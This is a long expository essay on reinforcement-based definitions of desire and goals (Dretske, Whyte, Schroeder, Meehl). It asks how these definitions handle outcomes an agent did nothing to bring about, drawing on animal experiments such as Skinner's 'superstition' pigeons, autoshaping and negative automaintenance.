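# Defining an agent's goals by what reinforces it, when the agent did nothing to bring the reward about

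## The definition and the cases that trouble it

On a reinforcement-based account of goals, facts about learning determine what an agent wants. People, other animals and some computer programs tend to repeat what has worked for them. A rat that finds food after pressing a lever, for example, presses it more often. Since the late 1980s several philosophers of mind have based a definition of goals on this tendency, and some AI researchers talk about the goals of trained systems in a similar way. In its simplest form, the definition is that an outcome O is an agent's goal if O would strengthen whatever behaviour of the agent led to it. Food is one of the rat's goals because it strengthens lever-pressing, while an electric shock is not, because rats stop doing things that are followed by shocks. The most widely held rival is the action-based theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's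 *Desire* (2009) describes as the view that to desire something is to be disposed to act to bring it about.

The learning definition is attractive because it can be applied without already knowing what the agent wants. Ordinarily, inferring people's wants from their behavior requires knowing their beliefs, and inferring their beliefs requires knowing their wants. A man who walks to the fridge may want chocolate and believe there is some inside, or want beer and believe there is beer, or want to get away from his guests. This circularity is a problem for philosophers who hope to explain in purely causal terms how a brain state can be about chocolate, and learning seems to offer a way out. If getting chocolate makes the man more likely to walk to the fridge the next time he is in the same state, and getting beer does not, then by this definition the state was a desire for chocolate, and one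 can find this out by counting his trips to the fridge.

Chandler (2006), in *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions*, wrote out a formal version on behalf of Jamie Whyte, a philosopher who had proposed the idea in 1991 without formalising it. An outcome G satisfies a desire D if and only if two things hold:

- there is an action A such that D causes A, A causes G, and G makes D go away;
- D's going away raises the probability that D will cause A in future.

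The condition that the desire goes away is not enough. Bertrand Russell proposed a similar theory in 1921, and Chandler repeats the standard objection to it. A glass of sour milk can end a desire for food, and a lifetime of failure can end an ambition, though nobody wanted the sour milk or the failure. But sour milk does not encourage anyone to drink it again the next time they are hungry. The definition therefore depends mainly on the reinforcement condition, which requires an action to reinforce.

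Suppose a woman wants rain for her garden. She can't make it rain, so she does nothing, and in the afternoon it rains. She got what she wanted, but the definition concerns behaviour that led to the rain, and none of hers did. If she was filling a kettle when the rain began, a crude learner in her place might fill kettles more often afterwards, even though filling the kettle didn't lead to the rain.

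If the definition means that *every* behaviour of hers that led to the rain grew stronger, it is trivially true, since there was no such behaviour. It is just as true of hail, an eclipse and everything else she did nothing to bring about. If it means that *some* behaviour of hers led to the rain and grew stronger, it is false, and rain was not her goal. Chandler's formula, with its "there is an action A", has this second consequence. The remaining option is to rely on the word "would" and consider what would have happened if some behaviour of hers had led to rain, which raises the question of how far the imagined case may depart from the facts.

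### Reward, reinforcement and the learning signal

A desire is a state of mind, and its fulfilment condition is the state of affairs that must hold for the desire to be fulfilled. "Goal" here means that state of affairs as the agent's aim. Rain fulfils an agent's desire for rain whether or not she enjoys it, because fulfilment is not a feeling. Fulfilment is passive when something other than the agent's own behaviour brings it about, as when it rains.

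Behaviour is narrower than bodily movement. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, explain the philosopher Fred Dretske's view that a movement belongs to an animal's behaviour when a salient part of its cause lies inside the animal. A rat's lever press is therefore the rat's behaviour, unless an experimenter takes hold of its paw and pushes the lever down with it. By the same test, a paralysed man whose nurse lifts his hand onto a switch has not done anything, even if the light comes on and he is glad of it.

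Reinforcement is a change in a learner, caused by an outcome, that makes the behaviour before the outcome more likely. A reward is an outcome (in algorithms, a number) that drives this kind of learning. The everyday meaning of "reward" is different, and the difference matters for unearned outcomes. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article *Three Faces of Desire*, which reviews Timothy Schroeder's book, observes that people ordinarily speak of rewards only where somebody deserved or consciously worked for something, whereas experimental psychologists mean any cause of reinforcement. Rain is therefore not a reward to a gardener in the everyday sense, but it can be one in the psychologists' sense, even though she did not earn it, if it reinforces something she did.

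The reviewer also worries that Schroeder's argument for his theory shifts from one sense of "reward" to the other. The argument is that learning theory explains what a reward is, and to be rewarded is to be given something one desires, so learning theory explains what desire is. If "reward" means different things in the two premises, the conclusion does not follow.

The learning signal is the internal quantity that drives the change. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, describes a system that keeps two running estimates, one of the reward the organism is receiving and one of the reward it had expected by now, and compares them:

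learning signal = reward received − reward expected

If an animal expected 2 units of reward and got 5, the signal is +3, and the behaviour that obtained the reward becomes more likely. If it expected 5 and got 2, the signal is −3, and the behaviour becomes less likely. If it expected 5 and got 5, the signal is zero and nothing changes, no matter how much the animal liked the reward.

The signal and the strengthening of behaviour are separate events, although the first usually produces the second. The subtraction has no term for an action, so a signal could in principle occur in an agent that had done nothing, or that had no behaviour to strengthen.

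### Three readings of the definition

On the history reading, an agent's goal is whatever has reinforced its behaviour in the past. Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) is the usual starting point, because it explains present behaviour by the learning that set it up. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, objects that this gives the past too large a role. He argues that if we were convinced someone had existed for exactly five minutes, we would still explain that person's actions by citing reasons, even though there would be no learning history to cite.

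On the disposition reading, a goal is what would reinforce behaviour if behaviour led to it. No behaviour need ever have done so, just as a glass can be fragile even if no one has ever dropped it. In *Can machines have desires?*, a student paper from Brown University, Tan describes the agent as so disposed that if the outcome follows a piece of behaviour, her disposition to produce that behaviour in similar circumstances grows stronger. Dretske's view is also partly dispositional. In Ludwig's summary, Dretske identifies a pure desire for some stimulus with the tendency for an inner state to become linked to a movement when the movement results in that stimulus.

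On the signal reading, a goal is whatever sets off the agent's learning signal, whether or not there is behaviour to strengthen. Schroeder and his co-author Nomy Arpaly hold a similar theory. Pober quotes them as saying that to desire something, P, for its own sake is "to constitute P as a reward", where a reward is whatever triggers the right sort of learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, on this theory, an organism could desire sunny days without feeling good about them, feeling bad about cloudy ones or being inclined to do anything about the weather.

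### Five test cases

The readings agree about the rat and its lever, but they begin to differ as the agent's control over the outcome decreases. Five cases illustrate the stages of that decrease.

*The lucky gardener.* Suppose the woman has a hose and wants the flower beds to get wet. She has watered them on hundreds of evenings, but this evening it rains before she gets up from her chair. Nothing she did today led to wet beds, so today there is no behavior to strengthen. But she has a long record of turning on the tap and finding that it worked, and in an obvious sense turning on the tap would have been strengthened today if she had done it. Most good luck is like this, bringing people things they could have got, or at least tried to get, for themselves.

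A woman who has gardened for thirty years has a stroke that leaves her unable to move. She watches from the window, still wanting the beds watered, and it rains. The stroke doesn't change what reinforced her behaviour in the past, but it is harder to say what would reinforce it now, because one has to imagine her moving again. She may also acquire new wants after the stroke, such as wanting the neighbour's new magnolia to flower. No action of hers ever led to that, or to anything much like it.

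Much depends on whether the injury took away the ability to act or the disposition to act. Defenders of the action-based theory point out that a person who is asleep, drugged or otherwise prevented from acting can still be disposed to act, and one might say the same of a paralysed woman. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a suggestion by the philosopher Galen Strawson that neurological damage might remove the dispositions themselves while leaving the person able to feel pleasure and displeasure. The defence would not cover that person, who would have no disposition left to be blocked.

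The gardener's daughter has been paralysed from birth and has never moved, but the parts of her brain that learn from reward work normally. She too watches the garden and, by any ordinary standard, wants it to rain. She has no past behaviour that anything could have reinforced, but one can reasonably say what her learning mechanism would do if she made a movement and something good came of it. One could also question whether she has no behaviour. She can presumably turn her attention from the roses to the sky, and perhaps reward could strengthen that. Dretske's definition would not count this as behaviour, since for him behaviour ends in a bodily movement, but a broader definition might.

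*The being that could never act.* Unlike the daughter, this being was not injured. It and others of its kind have no limbs, muscles or other parts for producing movement. The famous example is Strawson's Weather Watchers, rooted creatures with strong feelings about the weather. One can imagine the daughter cured, but to imagine this being acting, one has to imagine a different sort of creature, and it is unclear why what that creature would learn should be evidence of what this one wants. Tan thinks the move is illegitimate, because if something can be disposed to act in ways it never could, then humans are disposed to photosynthesise and to walk through walls. A separate question is whether the being has a learning signal. One can describe it as having feelings, a learning signal, or both, so a description of its feelings does not settle whether it has the signal.

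An agent can be in perfect health and still trouble the definition if she wants a committee to decide in her favour regardless of what she does. The example is Schroeder's, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups it with desiring that pi be a rational number and desiring never to have been born. Those two desires are impossible to satisfy, whereas committees do decide in people's favour. But if her lobbying led to the decision, the committee did not decide regardless of what she did, so she did not get what she wanted. One therefore cannot consistently imagine her behaviour leading to the outcome, and there is no clear answer to what would happen if it did. Weaker versions are easier to imagine, such as wanting the sun to shine tomorrow, where the only obstacle is that no human action can bring that about.

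Philosophers who hold the action-based theory face a similar difficulty, and the encyclopedia records two replies. Some say that such attitudes are wishes rather than desires. Others insist that these attitudes do involve dispositions to act, but that sensible people seldom act on them. Someone who defines goals by reinforcement could in principle give either reply.

### Causing an outcome and noticing it

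In all five cases the agent can see what happened. A separate problem arises when she can't, and discussions of passive fulfilment often confuse the two. In Whyte's own example, somebody slips cherries into a woman's handbag while she is looking elsewhere, so she didn't get the cherries for herself and doesn't know she has them. The table separates these two features.

| | The agent notices | The agent does not notice |
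|---|---|---|
| **The agent caused it** | She turns on the hose and watches the beds get wet. | She sets a timer and leaves; the hose runs while she is abroad, and she never hears whether it worked. |
| **The agent did not cause it** | It rains while she sits at the window. | It rains while she is abroad, and the beds are dry again when she returns. |

An outcome that nobody notices is a problem for any theory on which learning needs information. She set the timer, and it worked, but if she never learns that the beds are wet, nothing in her can change as a result. When she sees rain through the window, she has all the information she needs, and the only thing missing is an action of hers to credit. Solving the problem of the unnoticed hose, for example by asking what would reinforce an agent with better eyesight, would therefore not solve the problem of the rain.

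Reward in the technical sense differs from the fulfilment of a desire. As Pober notes, citing Schroeder, obtaining such a reward takes no effort, but an agent cannot fail to notice receiving it. A desire can be fulfilled without the agent noticing, so rain can fulfil the gardener's desire without being a reward. Conversely, if she mistakes the sound of the neighbour's sprinkler for rain, her learning signal may well jump even though no rain has fallen.

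Some desires can't be reinforced by being satisfied, because the agent will be dead by then and can't learn from the result. Chandler mentions the desire to be cremated and the desire that one's distant descendants prosper. A man can arrange his cremation by leaving instructions, while his descendants may prosper without his having done anything to help. Whyte accepted that desires of this kind need some other account.

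## Animal experiments with rewards that no behaviour earned, 1898 to the 1970s

The idea that outcomes strengthen the behaviour before them goes back to the American psychologist Edward Thorndike, who began publishing experiments on animal learning in 1898. According to his law of effect, an animal tends to repeat a response that leads to a satisfying state and to give up one that leads to an annoying state. To define these words without relying on reports of pleasure or pain, Thorndike called a state satisfying if the animal makes no effort to escape it and often works to reach or maintain it.

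That definition fits paralysed animals badly. A paralysed dog does nothing to avoid either food or an electric shock, and nothing to attain or preserve any state of affairs, so a test based only on its behaviour can't distinguish food from shocks.

Psychologists mostly worried that the law of effect was circular. Postman (1947) gave this danger great weight in his review of the dispute, *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect*. An experimenter can find out whether food satisfies a rat only by seeing whether the rat learns when food follows its responses. Saying that the rat learned because food is satisfying then seems to mean only that it learned because it learned. Defining goals by reinforcement has the same problem. If food is the rat's goal only in the sense that food strengthens lever-pressing, saying that the rat presses more because food is its goal seems to explain nothing.

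The behaviourist B. F. Skinner saw no circularity here. He held that some stimuli strengthen responses and others don't, and that "reinforcing" is the word for those that do. In *Reinforcement, explanation, and B. F. Skinner*, Epstein (1978) defended him in a similar way, arguing that reinforcement is a name for certain observed facts, not a hypothesis about what underlies them. This removes the circularity but leaves little to say about an agent who has done nothing. Reinforcement is then the fact that a response became more frequent because of what followed it, and there is no such fact if it rained while the gardener stayed in her chair.

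### Meehl's answer

Meehl (1950), in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect*, offered a broader reply. He imagined a Martian who has never felt hunger or pleasure, watching a rat run through a T-shaped maze. At first the rat turns left and right about equally often, but after more runs it nearly always turns right. A right turn twists the rat's body to the right, puts it in a knotty wooden box, and brings it closer to a green wall, the North Pole, a dynamo on the other side of the campus, and a cup of sunflower seeds. The Martian varies these one at a time and finds that only the seeds matter, a great deal to a rat that hasn't eaten for 23 hours and very little to one that has just eaten.

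So far the Martian knows only that seeds strengthen right turns in one maze. He then tries the seeds on other rats and other tasks, and finds that they also strengthen lever-pressing, chain-pulling and marble-rolling. Meehl defined a reinforcer as a stimulus that strengthens at least one learnable response, where a response is learnable if some kind of experience can strengthen it. He called a reinforcer trans-situational if it strengthens *all* of the animal's learnable responses. His Weak Law of Effect is the claim that all reinforcers are trans-situational. His Strong Law adds that no response grows stronger through learning without such a reinforcer.

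Either law could turn out to be false. The weak one would be false if some stimulus strengthened lever-pressing but not chain-pulling in a species that can learn both. Meehl already knew of awkward cases. He thought it would be next to impossible to teach a very hungry cat to carry fresh liver across a room, put it in a box and come back for its reward, because the cat would eat the liver. Even so, using the seeds to explain why a rat learned to pull a chain is no longer circular, because the evidence that seeds strengthen behaviour came from mazes and levers.

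Meehl's answer supplies a disposition reading for an animal that is doing nothing now, though he was not writing about desire. Once the Martian has done his experiments, he can say that sunflower seeds are a reinforcer for a hungry rat asleep in its cage. They remain one if somebody tips a handful into the cage while the rat sits still. No habit grows stronger on that occasion, but the claim does not depend on it. The same is true of the gardener who owns a hose. Wet flower beds have strengthened her habit of turning on the tap, and they would presumably strengthen other habits that led to them.

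Meehl also compared reinforcement to force in physics. Physicists define force by the acceleration it produces, but they also apply the concept to structures that don't move, such as a bridge that stands still under load because other forces oppose the load. Meehl thought that a reinforcer might likewise fail to strengthen a response because something interferes. The comparison is less helpful for the idle rat, because nothing interferes with the seeds and there is no response for them to strengthen.

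This reading extends only partly to an individual that has never moved. Meehl's generalisations are about species, and he held that sugar is a reinforcer from rats to humans. A woman paralysed from birth is human, so there is some reason to think that sugar would strengthen her responses if she could make any. But no law about the species predicts a desire for rain on a particular garden, and Meehl conceded that differences in heredity and history make it much harder to know what will reinforce a given individual.

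Meehl's definitions give contradictory answers for a being that could never act. He set aside responses that an animal's anatomy rules out, such as an elephant's threading a needle, as a trivial exception to his law. For the Weather Watchers, Strawson's rooted creatures, every response is of this kind. Because they have no learnable responses, no stimulus strengthens even one, so nothing is a reinforcer for them. But for the same reason, it is trivially true that any stimulus, whether sunshine or hail, strengthens all of their learnable responses.

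Meehl wrote that psychologists infer an animal's needs from what strengthens its behaviour, but that the need may still come before the strengthening in the order of causes. In that case, strengthening would be evidence of a goal but not what makes it a goal. Meehl also reported that the click of an empty food dispenser seemed to reinforce rats that had never had a chance to connect it with food. He was unsure whether it would be useful to say that such a rat *needs* to hear a click, but someone who defines goals by reinforcement has to count the click as one of the rat's goals.

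### Pigeons on a timer

In the Martian's maze, the rat always gets its seeds by turning right. In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon*, Skinner (1948) instead gave pigeons food regardless of what they did. He reduced the birds to 75 percent of their well-fed weight and put each in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock swung a food hopper into place at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, and the bird had five seconds to eat.

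Six of the eight birds developed habits so definite that two observers counting them could agree perfectly. One walked anticlockwise around the cage, making two or three turns between meals. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums, and one made brushing movements towards the floor. Skinner thought the explanation was obvious. A bird that happens to be turning when the hopper arrives then turns a little more often, so it is more likely to be turning when the hopper next arrives.

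The habits could persist long after the food stopped. One pigeon, fed once a minute, began hopping from its right foot to its left. When Skinner stopped the food, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before it mostly stopped. The hopping returned when he resumed the feeding. After he extinguished it a second time, the same schedule produced a different habit, walking about the cage.

If Skinner was right, passive fulfilment can still strengthen behaviour, because animals are nearly always doing something, and whatever they are doing can grow stronger even if it had no effect. But Chandler's formula requires the action to cause the outcome, and circling did not cause the food to arrive. The formula therefore implies that the food satisfied no desire of the circling pigeon, which is hard to believe because the bird was at three-quarters of its normal weight.

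A defender of the formula could require only that the behaviour come just before the outcome. Then the woman who was filling her kettle when the rain began would count as having rain as a goal, provided that she filled kettles more often afterwards. She probably won't, because she knows that filling a kettle doesn't cause rain, and that knowledge seems a poor reason to conclude that she never wanted rain.

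Skinner's account also implies that rare rewards will have little effect of this kind, and that rain once a fortnight should have almost none. He pointed out that two seconds after the hopper leaves, a pigeon is nearly always standing close to where it was, but ten seconds later it might be anywhere. When food comes at short intervals, the same act is therefore likely to coincide with it twice in a row. When the intervals are long, the bird repeats the act many times without food and the habit dies away. Skinner found 15-second intervals very effective and one-minute intervals much less so.

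In *The "Superstition" Experiment* (1971), Staddon and Simmelhag repeated the procedure and recorded the birds' behaviour in much more detail. Four pigeons received food whatever they did, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals that averaged 8 seconds. Simmelhag watched them and pressed buttons for sixteen kinds of behaviour, so she and Staddon could plot what each bird was doing in each second after food arrived.

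Once the birds had settled down, they turned in circles, flapped their wings or sidled along the wall just after eating, and the details varied from bird to bird. As the next meal approached, nearly all of them pecked at the wall with the food opening in it. Staddon and Simmelhag suspected that some of the rituals Skinner described had occurred early in the interval between meals. If so, food had seldom come straight after those rituals and could hardly have reinforced them by accident.

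The way the pecking began was stronger evidence against Skinner's explanation. In the first few sessions, three of the four birds spent most of their time with their heads in the food opening, so this was the behaviour that food most often followed. By the law of effect it should have grown stronger, but it disappeared quite suddenly and pecking replaced it. One bird switched between its seventh and eighth sessions, without having pecked in any earlier session. Once a bird had started pecking, it never switched to anything else over another 45 to 140 sessions.

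Pigeons peck at food, so this looked more like Pavlovian conditioning, which Ivan Pavlov had studied in dogs. In such conditioning, a signal that regularly comes before food begins to produce some of the behaviour that food itself produces. Here the signal was the time since the last meal. Staddon and Simmelhag did not think Pavlovian conditioning explained every case, since one of their birds kept its head in the food opening until they changed its schedule, and other laboratories had seen rituals that lasted. Four birds and one observer are also limited evidence for rejecting a theory. Timberlake and Lucas (1985) still counted accidental reinforcement as one of the two main explanations of superstition in pigeons. Skinner never conceded. In a passage that the B. F. Skinner Foundation quotes from *Upon Further Reflection*, he wrote that he had repeated his observation many times, often as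 a lecture demonstration.

### Pecking that food did not reinforce

In *Auto-shaping of the pigeon's key-peck*, Brown and Jenkins (1968) briefly lit a response key, a small disc that pigeons can peck, and then delivered food regardless of what the bird had done. The pigeons reliably began to peck the key. Comparison groups showed that this depended on pairing light and food in that order. Lewon and Domjan (2026), in *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, report that 68 of the 70 birds pecked at some point in 160 trials, and that most of them first pecked between the 20th and 40th trials.

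Skinner's explanation could explain a bird's later pecks at the key, because food often came soon after them. It cannot explain the first peck, because there were no earlier pecks for food to reinforce.

Some observations by Rachlin (1969) count against the objection that the food had strengthened something earlier, such as turning towards the light, and that this turning gradually developed into pecking. He gave pigeons a series of electric shocks and lit the key just before the shocks automatically let up. The birds learned to peck the key, but he saw little or no turning towards it before the first peck, and he saw little in birds that he trained with food. The pecking in his experiment is also hard to explain on the simplest Pavlovian account. Food makes a pigeon peck, but as Staddon and Simmelhag noted, it is not clear that shock does.

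Still, autoshaping shows that an unearned reward can change an animal without strengthening whatever the animal was doing. The bird learns something about the light and the food, and this learning leads to new behaviour. If learning needs only a signal followed by a reward, the gardener's daughter might learn even though she has never moved. The pigeon experiments don't prove that she would, because the birds could all move, and their pecking was the only sign that they had learned anything.

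A year later Williams and Williams changed the rules so that pigeons lost their food by pecking. As Lewon and Domjan describe the experiment, on each trial a key lit up for six seconds and then grain arrived, unless the bird pecked the key. All ten pigeons trained under this rule from the beginning started pecking, and nine kept it up. Other birds, which had at first received food after pecking, pecked only slightly less under the new rule and were still pecking after more than a thousand trials. Sheffield had earlier done the same with dogs, withholding food whenever they salivated. One dog, Vicki, kept salivating through 800 trials.

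In *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, Schwartz and Williams gave each pigeon two kinds of trial. On trials with a red key, pecking cancelled the food. On trials with a white key, food came whether or not the bird pecked, but only as often as the bird had obtained it on red trials. Matching one condition to the results of another in this way is called yoking, and it rules out the possibility that the animals behave differently only because they get more food in one condition. The pigeons were sensitive to the rule on the red key, although it did not stop them pecking.

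The size of the effect is also in doubt. Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi (2014), in *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, report that Sanabria and colleagues later used a slightly different procedure and saw much less of this self-defeating pecking. Lesaint and colleagues suggest that differences between pigeons explain the conflict. Their computer model combines a system that works out the consequences of actions with one that makes the bird approach things that have come before food. A simulated pigeon that relies mainly on the second system pecks the light and loses the food. The idea fits another finding, that birds which could not stop pecking would switch to a second light if they had one they could peck without losing food. Lesaint and colleagues set the model's parameters by hand and aimed only for a rough match, so it shows only that differences between birds could explain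 the conflict.

Self-defeating pecking undermines one attraction of the learning definition, that it seemed to identify goals from behaviour alone. Counting a man's trips to the fridge seemed enough to find out whether he wanted chocolate or beer. But a pigeon whose pecking leads to a missed meal goes on to peck more, so a careless observer who counted its pecks and noted their results would conclude that its goal was to miss meals. The definition can avoid this conclusion because the missed meals didn't cause the increase in pecking. The most likely cause was the food that arrived on the trials when the bird *didn't* peck. Identifying that cause requires knowing how the bird learns, so the theory relies on facts about the learning mechanism as much as on facts about behaviour.

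### Free rewards that weaken behaviour

All this leaves open what unearned rewards do to an action that used to be worth performing. The answer turns on contingency, the degree to which an outcome is more likely given an action than without it. One way to measure it is as a difference between two probabilities:

contingency = P(reward | response) − P(reward | no response)

The effect of contingency is hard to study because animals control how often they respond, and on many schedules this also changes the probabilities of reward. Hammond (1980), in *The effect of contingency upon the appetitive conditioning of free-operant behavior*, avoided this problem with 57 rats that pressed a lever for water. In each second of the experiment, the equipment delivered water with one probability if the rat pressed and a separate probability if it didn't.

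In a made-up example, a press brings water with probability 0.05 and water never comes otherwise, so the contingency is 0.05. If water also arrives with probability 0.05 in the seconds when the rat does nothing, it follows a press as often as before, but the contingency is zero because the rat would get just as much water if it left the lever alone.

If reinforcement depends only on the order of events, as Skinner thought, pressing should continue despite this change. Several experimenters tried something similar with pigeons. They trained the birds to peck a key for food, then delivered the food at about the same intervals whether or not the birds pecked. According to the review *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules*, the pecking often fell to almost nothing. The review argues that a follower of Skinner could not explain every case by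 saying that the free food had accidentally strengthened some other behaviour, which then crowded out the pecking.

Staddon and Simmelhag give another reason for caution. Their pigeons pecked as much when food was free as when they had to earn it, but with free food they pecked at various places on the wall. Staddon and Simmelhag suggested that making food depend on pecks at a key may mainly determine *where* a pigeon pecks. Because the switch behind a key records only the pecks that hit the key, some of the birds whose key-pecking collapsed may have gone on pecking somewhere else.

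Even so, free rewards evidently can weaken a response, at least in the form the experimenter was measuring. This is a bigger problem for a reinforcement-based account than an unearned reward that strengthens nothing. If it rains on the gardener's flower beds every evening for a month, she will stop turning on the tap because the beds are already wet, though she wants them wet as much as ever. Anyone who inferred her goals from that change in behaviour would wrongly conclude that she wants to avoid wet beds.

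A defender of the disposition reading can reply that the rain weakened her habit because the tap no longer made any difference, and that if the tap began to matter again, wet beds would strengthen the habit as before. Meehl's laws contain the same proviso, since they describe what happens when an experimenter makes the seeds *contingent* on a response. So we have to imagine that the outcome depends on what the agent does, not just that it follows her action. This is easy to imagine for a gardener with a hose, but the woman who wants the committee to decide in her favour wants this regardless of what she does, so she wants the contingency to be zero.

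## Desire defined by what reinforces it: Dretske and Whyte, from 1988

Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) uses reinforcement to explain what animals believe and want, whereas Meehl used it to explain what rats learn. Dretske's model is also a rat that presses a lever for food.

Dretske asked how people's reasons can explain what their bodies do. Ludwig gives the example of raising his arm to turn on his computer. Physiologists could presumably explain the arm's motion by nerves and muscles alone, which seems to leave nothing for his reasons to explain.

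Dretske's solution distinguishes what starts a process from what set it up. Lockery and Stich illustrate this with a friend's garage door that opens by itself on a warm day. The heat bent a metal strip in a thermostat, which closed a circuit and started the motor. Dretske calls this the triggering cause. It doesn't explain why anyone connected a thermostat to the door. Perhaps the friend found that opening the door cools the house, or perhaps he did it as a joke. Dretske calls whatever led the friend to connect it the structuring cause. He thought that reasons explain behavior as structuring causes, by accounting for how a brain came to be wired as it is.

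Suppose a rat can get food by pressing a lever, but only when a light is on. Some state of the rat's brain, C, occurs when the light is on, but at first C doesn't make the rat press the lever. Eventually the rat happens to press it while the light is on, and gets food. After this has happened enough times, C causes the rat to press the lever. C acquired this role through learning because it occurs when the light is on. A state that occurs when a fan is humming would not have acquired it. Dretske concludes that C has come to represent the light, and he counts C as a simple belief that the light is on.

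Dretske introduces desire because food does not have this effect on every rat. Meehl's Martian found that sunflower seeds matter very little to a rat that has just eaten. Some other state of the rat, which we would ordinarily call hunger, enables food to strengthen behaviour. For Dretske, the object of a desire is the outcome that is reinforcing while the animal has the desire. Hunger is a desire for food because food strengthens lever-pressing in hungry rats, and thirst is similarly a desire for water.

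The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected to Dretske's requirement that learning connect an inner state to a movement, since evolution or an engineer could also connect them because of what the state indicates. Butlin (2022) discusses this objection in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, which applies Dretske's theory to machines. One reply is that without this requirement, the theory would count thermostats as agents, along with the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin finds this reply unsatisfying by itself, though he grants Dretske the point for the sake of argument.

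Dennett's objection matters for the gardener's daughter, who has been paralysed from birth. If evolution can determine what an inner state is a desire for, her hunger could be a desire for food even though she has never learned a movement that gets her any. But evolution can hardly have given her a desire for rain on one particular garden.

### A sea slug and an unearned shock

In 1989 neurobiologists knew little about how animals learn to press levers but much more about Pavlovian conditioning, so Lockery and Stich compared Dretske's theory with Pavlovian conditioning. Their main example was *Aplysia*, a sea slug that pulls in its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. The nerve cells that sense the touch connect directly to the cells that move the gill. In the experiments they describe, researchers paired the activity of one touch cell with a shock to the tail. Afterwards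 that cell made the gill withdraw more strongly, but a touch cell whose activity they had not paired with the shock did not. Lockery and Stich thought this fitted Dretske's theory well, since learning had given one inner state more control over a movement because of what that state indicated.

The slug did nothing to bring about the shock, so an inner state can acquire its function, and with it what Dretske regards as its meaning, through an event the animal didn't cause. This is some help to a theory of what paralysed animals believe.

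It helps much less with a theory of what they want. The shock strengthened a movement, so if strengthening a movement were enough to make something a goal, the slug would want shocks. Dretske's definition avoids this conclusion because it requires the movement to result in the outcome, and pulling in the gill doesn't result in a shock. But the same requirement excludes the rain that falls while the gardener sits in her chair. Anyone who drops it so that this rain can count as a goal needs another way to exclude the shocks. Schroeder's later theory tries to provide one by tying desire to a particular learning signal.

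### From what did reinforce to what would

Shojaeenejad (2017), in *Success Semantics*, a master's thesis from the University of Alberta, reads Dretske as relying on what has actually reinforced an animal. His example is Mickey, who presses a button when he is hungry and a human is present. On this reading, Mickey wants to press the button in a human's presence, and not merely when there are human-like sounds, because pressing it in a human's presence is what reinforced the habit. Shojaeenejad adds that Dretske seems to need facts about what *would* have reinforced Mickey too. If every human Mickey met also made human-like sounds, his actual history does not determine which of the two mattered.

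Ludwig's objection about a person who has existed for only five minutes applies to this reliance on actual history. Shojaeenejad uses a similar case, Swampman, an imaginary being who comes into existence by chance as an exact physical copy of an ordinary man. Swampman could apparently want to sit down. Philosophers disagree about how seriously to take such an odd case, but the gardener's daughter raises the same difficulty without a being that appears by chance. She has a past but has never moved, so on the history reading she wants nothing.

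Jamie Whyte's 1991 theory avoids both results by defining desires by what would reinforce the agent, even if the reinforcement never happens. As Shojaeenejad explains, sitting in a chair would strengthen Swampman's tendency to sit in chairs, so he can want to sit down even if he vanishes a few seconds later without having done so.

### Beliefs and successful action

Whyte's account of desire grew out of his work on belief. In 1927 Frank Ramsey discussed a chicken whose behaviour towards some caterpillars is useful if and only if they are poisonous, and suggested that one might call such behaviour a belief that they are poisonous. According to Nanay (2012, *Success semantics*), Ramsey meant this only for simple beliefs, and Whyte extended it to all beliefs. On Whyte's theory, known as success semantics, a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that acting on the belief will fulfil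 the desire behind the action. Suppose a man who wants cookies goes to the cupboard. The state that sends him there is the belief that the cookies are in the cupboard, because that is the condition under which going there will get him cookies.

One true belief does little to guarantee that an action succeeds, since the man may be right about the cookies but wrong about where the cupboard is. Success semanticists reply that the same belief contributes to many actions, combined with different other beliefs each time. They take its content to be what it contributes to the success of all these actions, which one can work out roughly as one solves simultaneous equations.

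The cupboard might also be locked, though the man has no belief about locks. Whyte's solution was that the man also believes nothing stands in his way. Nanay objects that people can act without this belief, as long as they don't believe that something does stand in their way. The theory would explain nothing if the extra belief were defined as whichever belief would guarantee success if true, because true beliefs would then guarantee success by definition. Nanay prefers a weaker theory that covers only the simple mental states that directly guide movement, and requires only that their accuracy make success more likely. Shojaeenejad borrows the weaker requirement and applies it to beliefs in general.

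Luck can also make an action succeed when the belief behind it is false. Shojaeenejad imagines wanting exactly one pot on his desk and no others at home. He buys one, falsely believing that he hasn't already done so. While he is out, a thief steals the pot that was on the desk, so when he puts the new one there, he has exactly what he wanted. The theft helped fulfil his desire, but the result can still reinforce his going out to buy a pot. Passive fulfilment is the extreme case of such outside help, because the agent does nothing.

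This explains belief by the fulfilment of desires, so Whyte also needs an account of what fulfils a desire. The natural one is that a desire is for whatever it would lead the agent to bring about if her beliefs were true, which makes each account depend on the other. For example, the cookie desire is for cookies because it would get the man cookies if he were right about the cupboard. Together, the two accounts imply only that two kinds of inner state combine to produce behaviour, and that this behaviour gives states of one kind a certain property when states of the other kind have a certain property. As Shojaeenejad points out, this does not even settle which states are the beliefs and which are the desires.

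### What ends a desire

Whyte therefore looked for some desires, which he called basic desires, whose objects he could identify without mentioning beliefs. Chandler's formulation of Whyte's view requires an actual action that brings about the outcome. Shojaeenejad's version depends only on what would happen. In that version, a state is a basic desire for an outcome O if O would make the state go away and, in doing so, would strengthen the behaviour that led to O.

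One obvious objection to the condition that the desire goes away is that a woman who has just drunk a cup of tea may want another, which suggests that getting what she wanted did not end her desire. Whyte replied that the tea did end her desire for the first cup, and that her desire for a second is either new or one she had all along.

The other is the sour-milk objection, that things nobody wants can also end a desire. A punch in the stomach, for example, may end a man's hunger. Whyte replied with the reinforcement condition, which the punch fails because it does not make the man more likely, when he is next hungry, to repeat whatever led to it.

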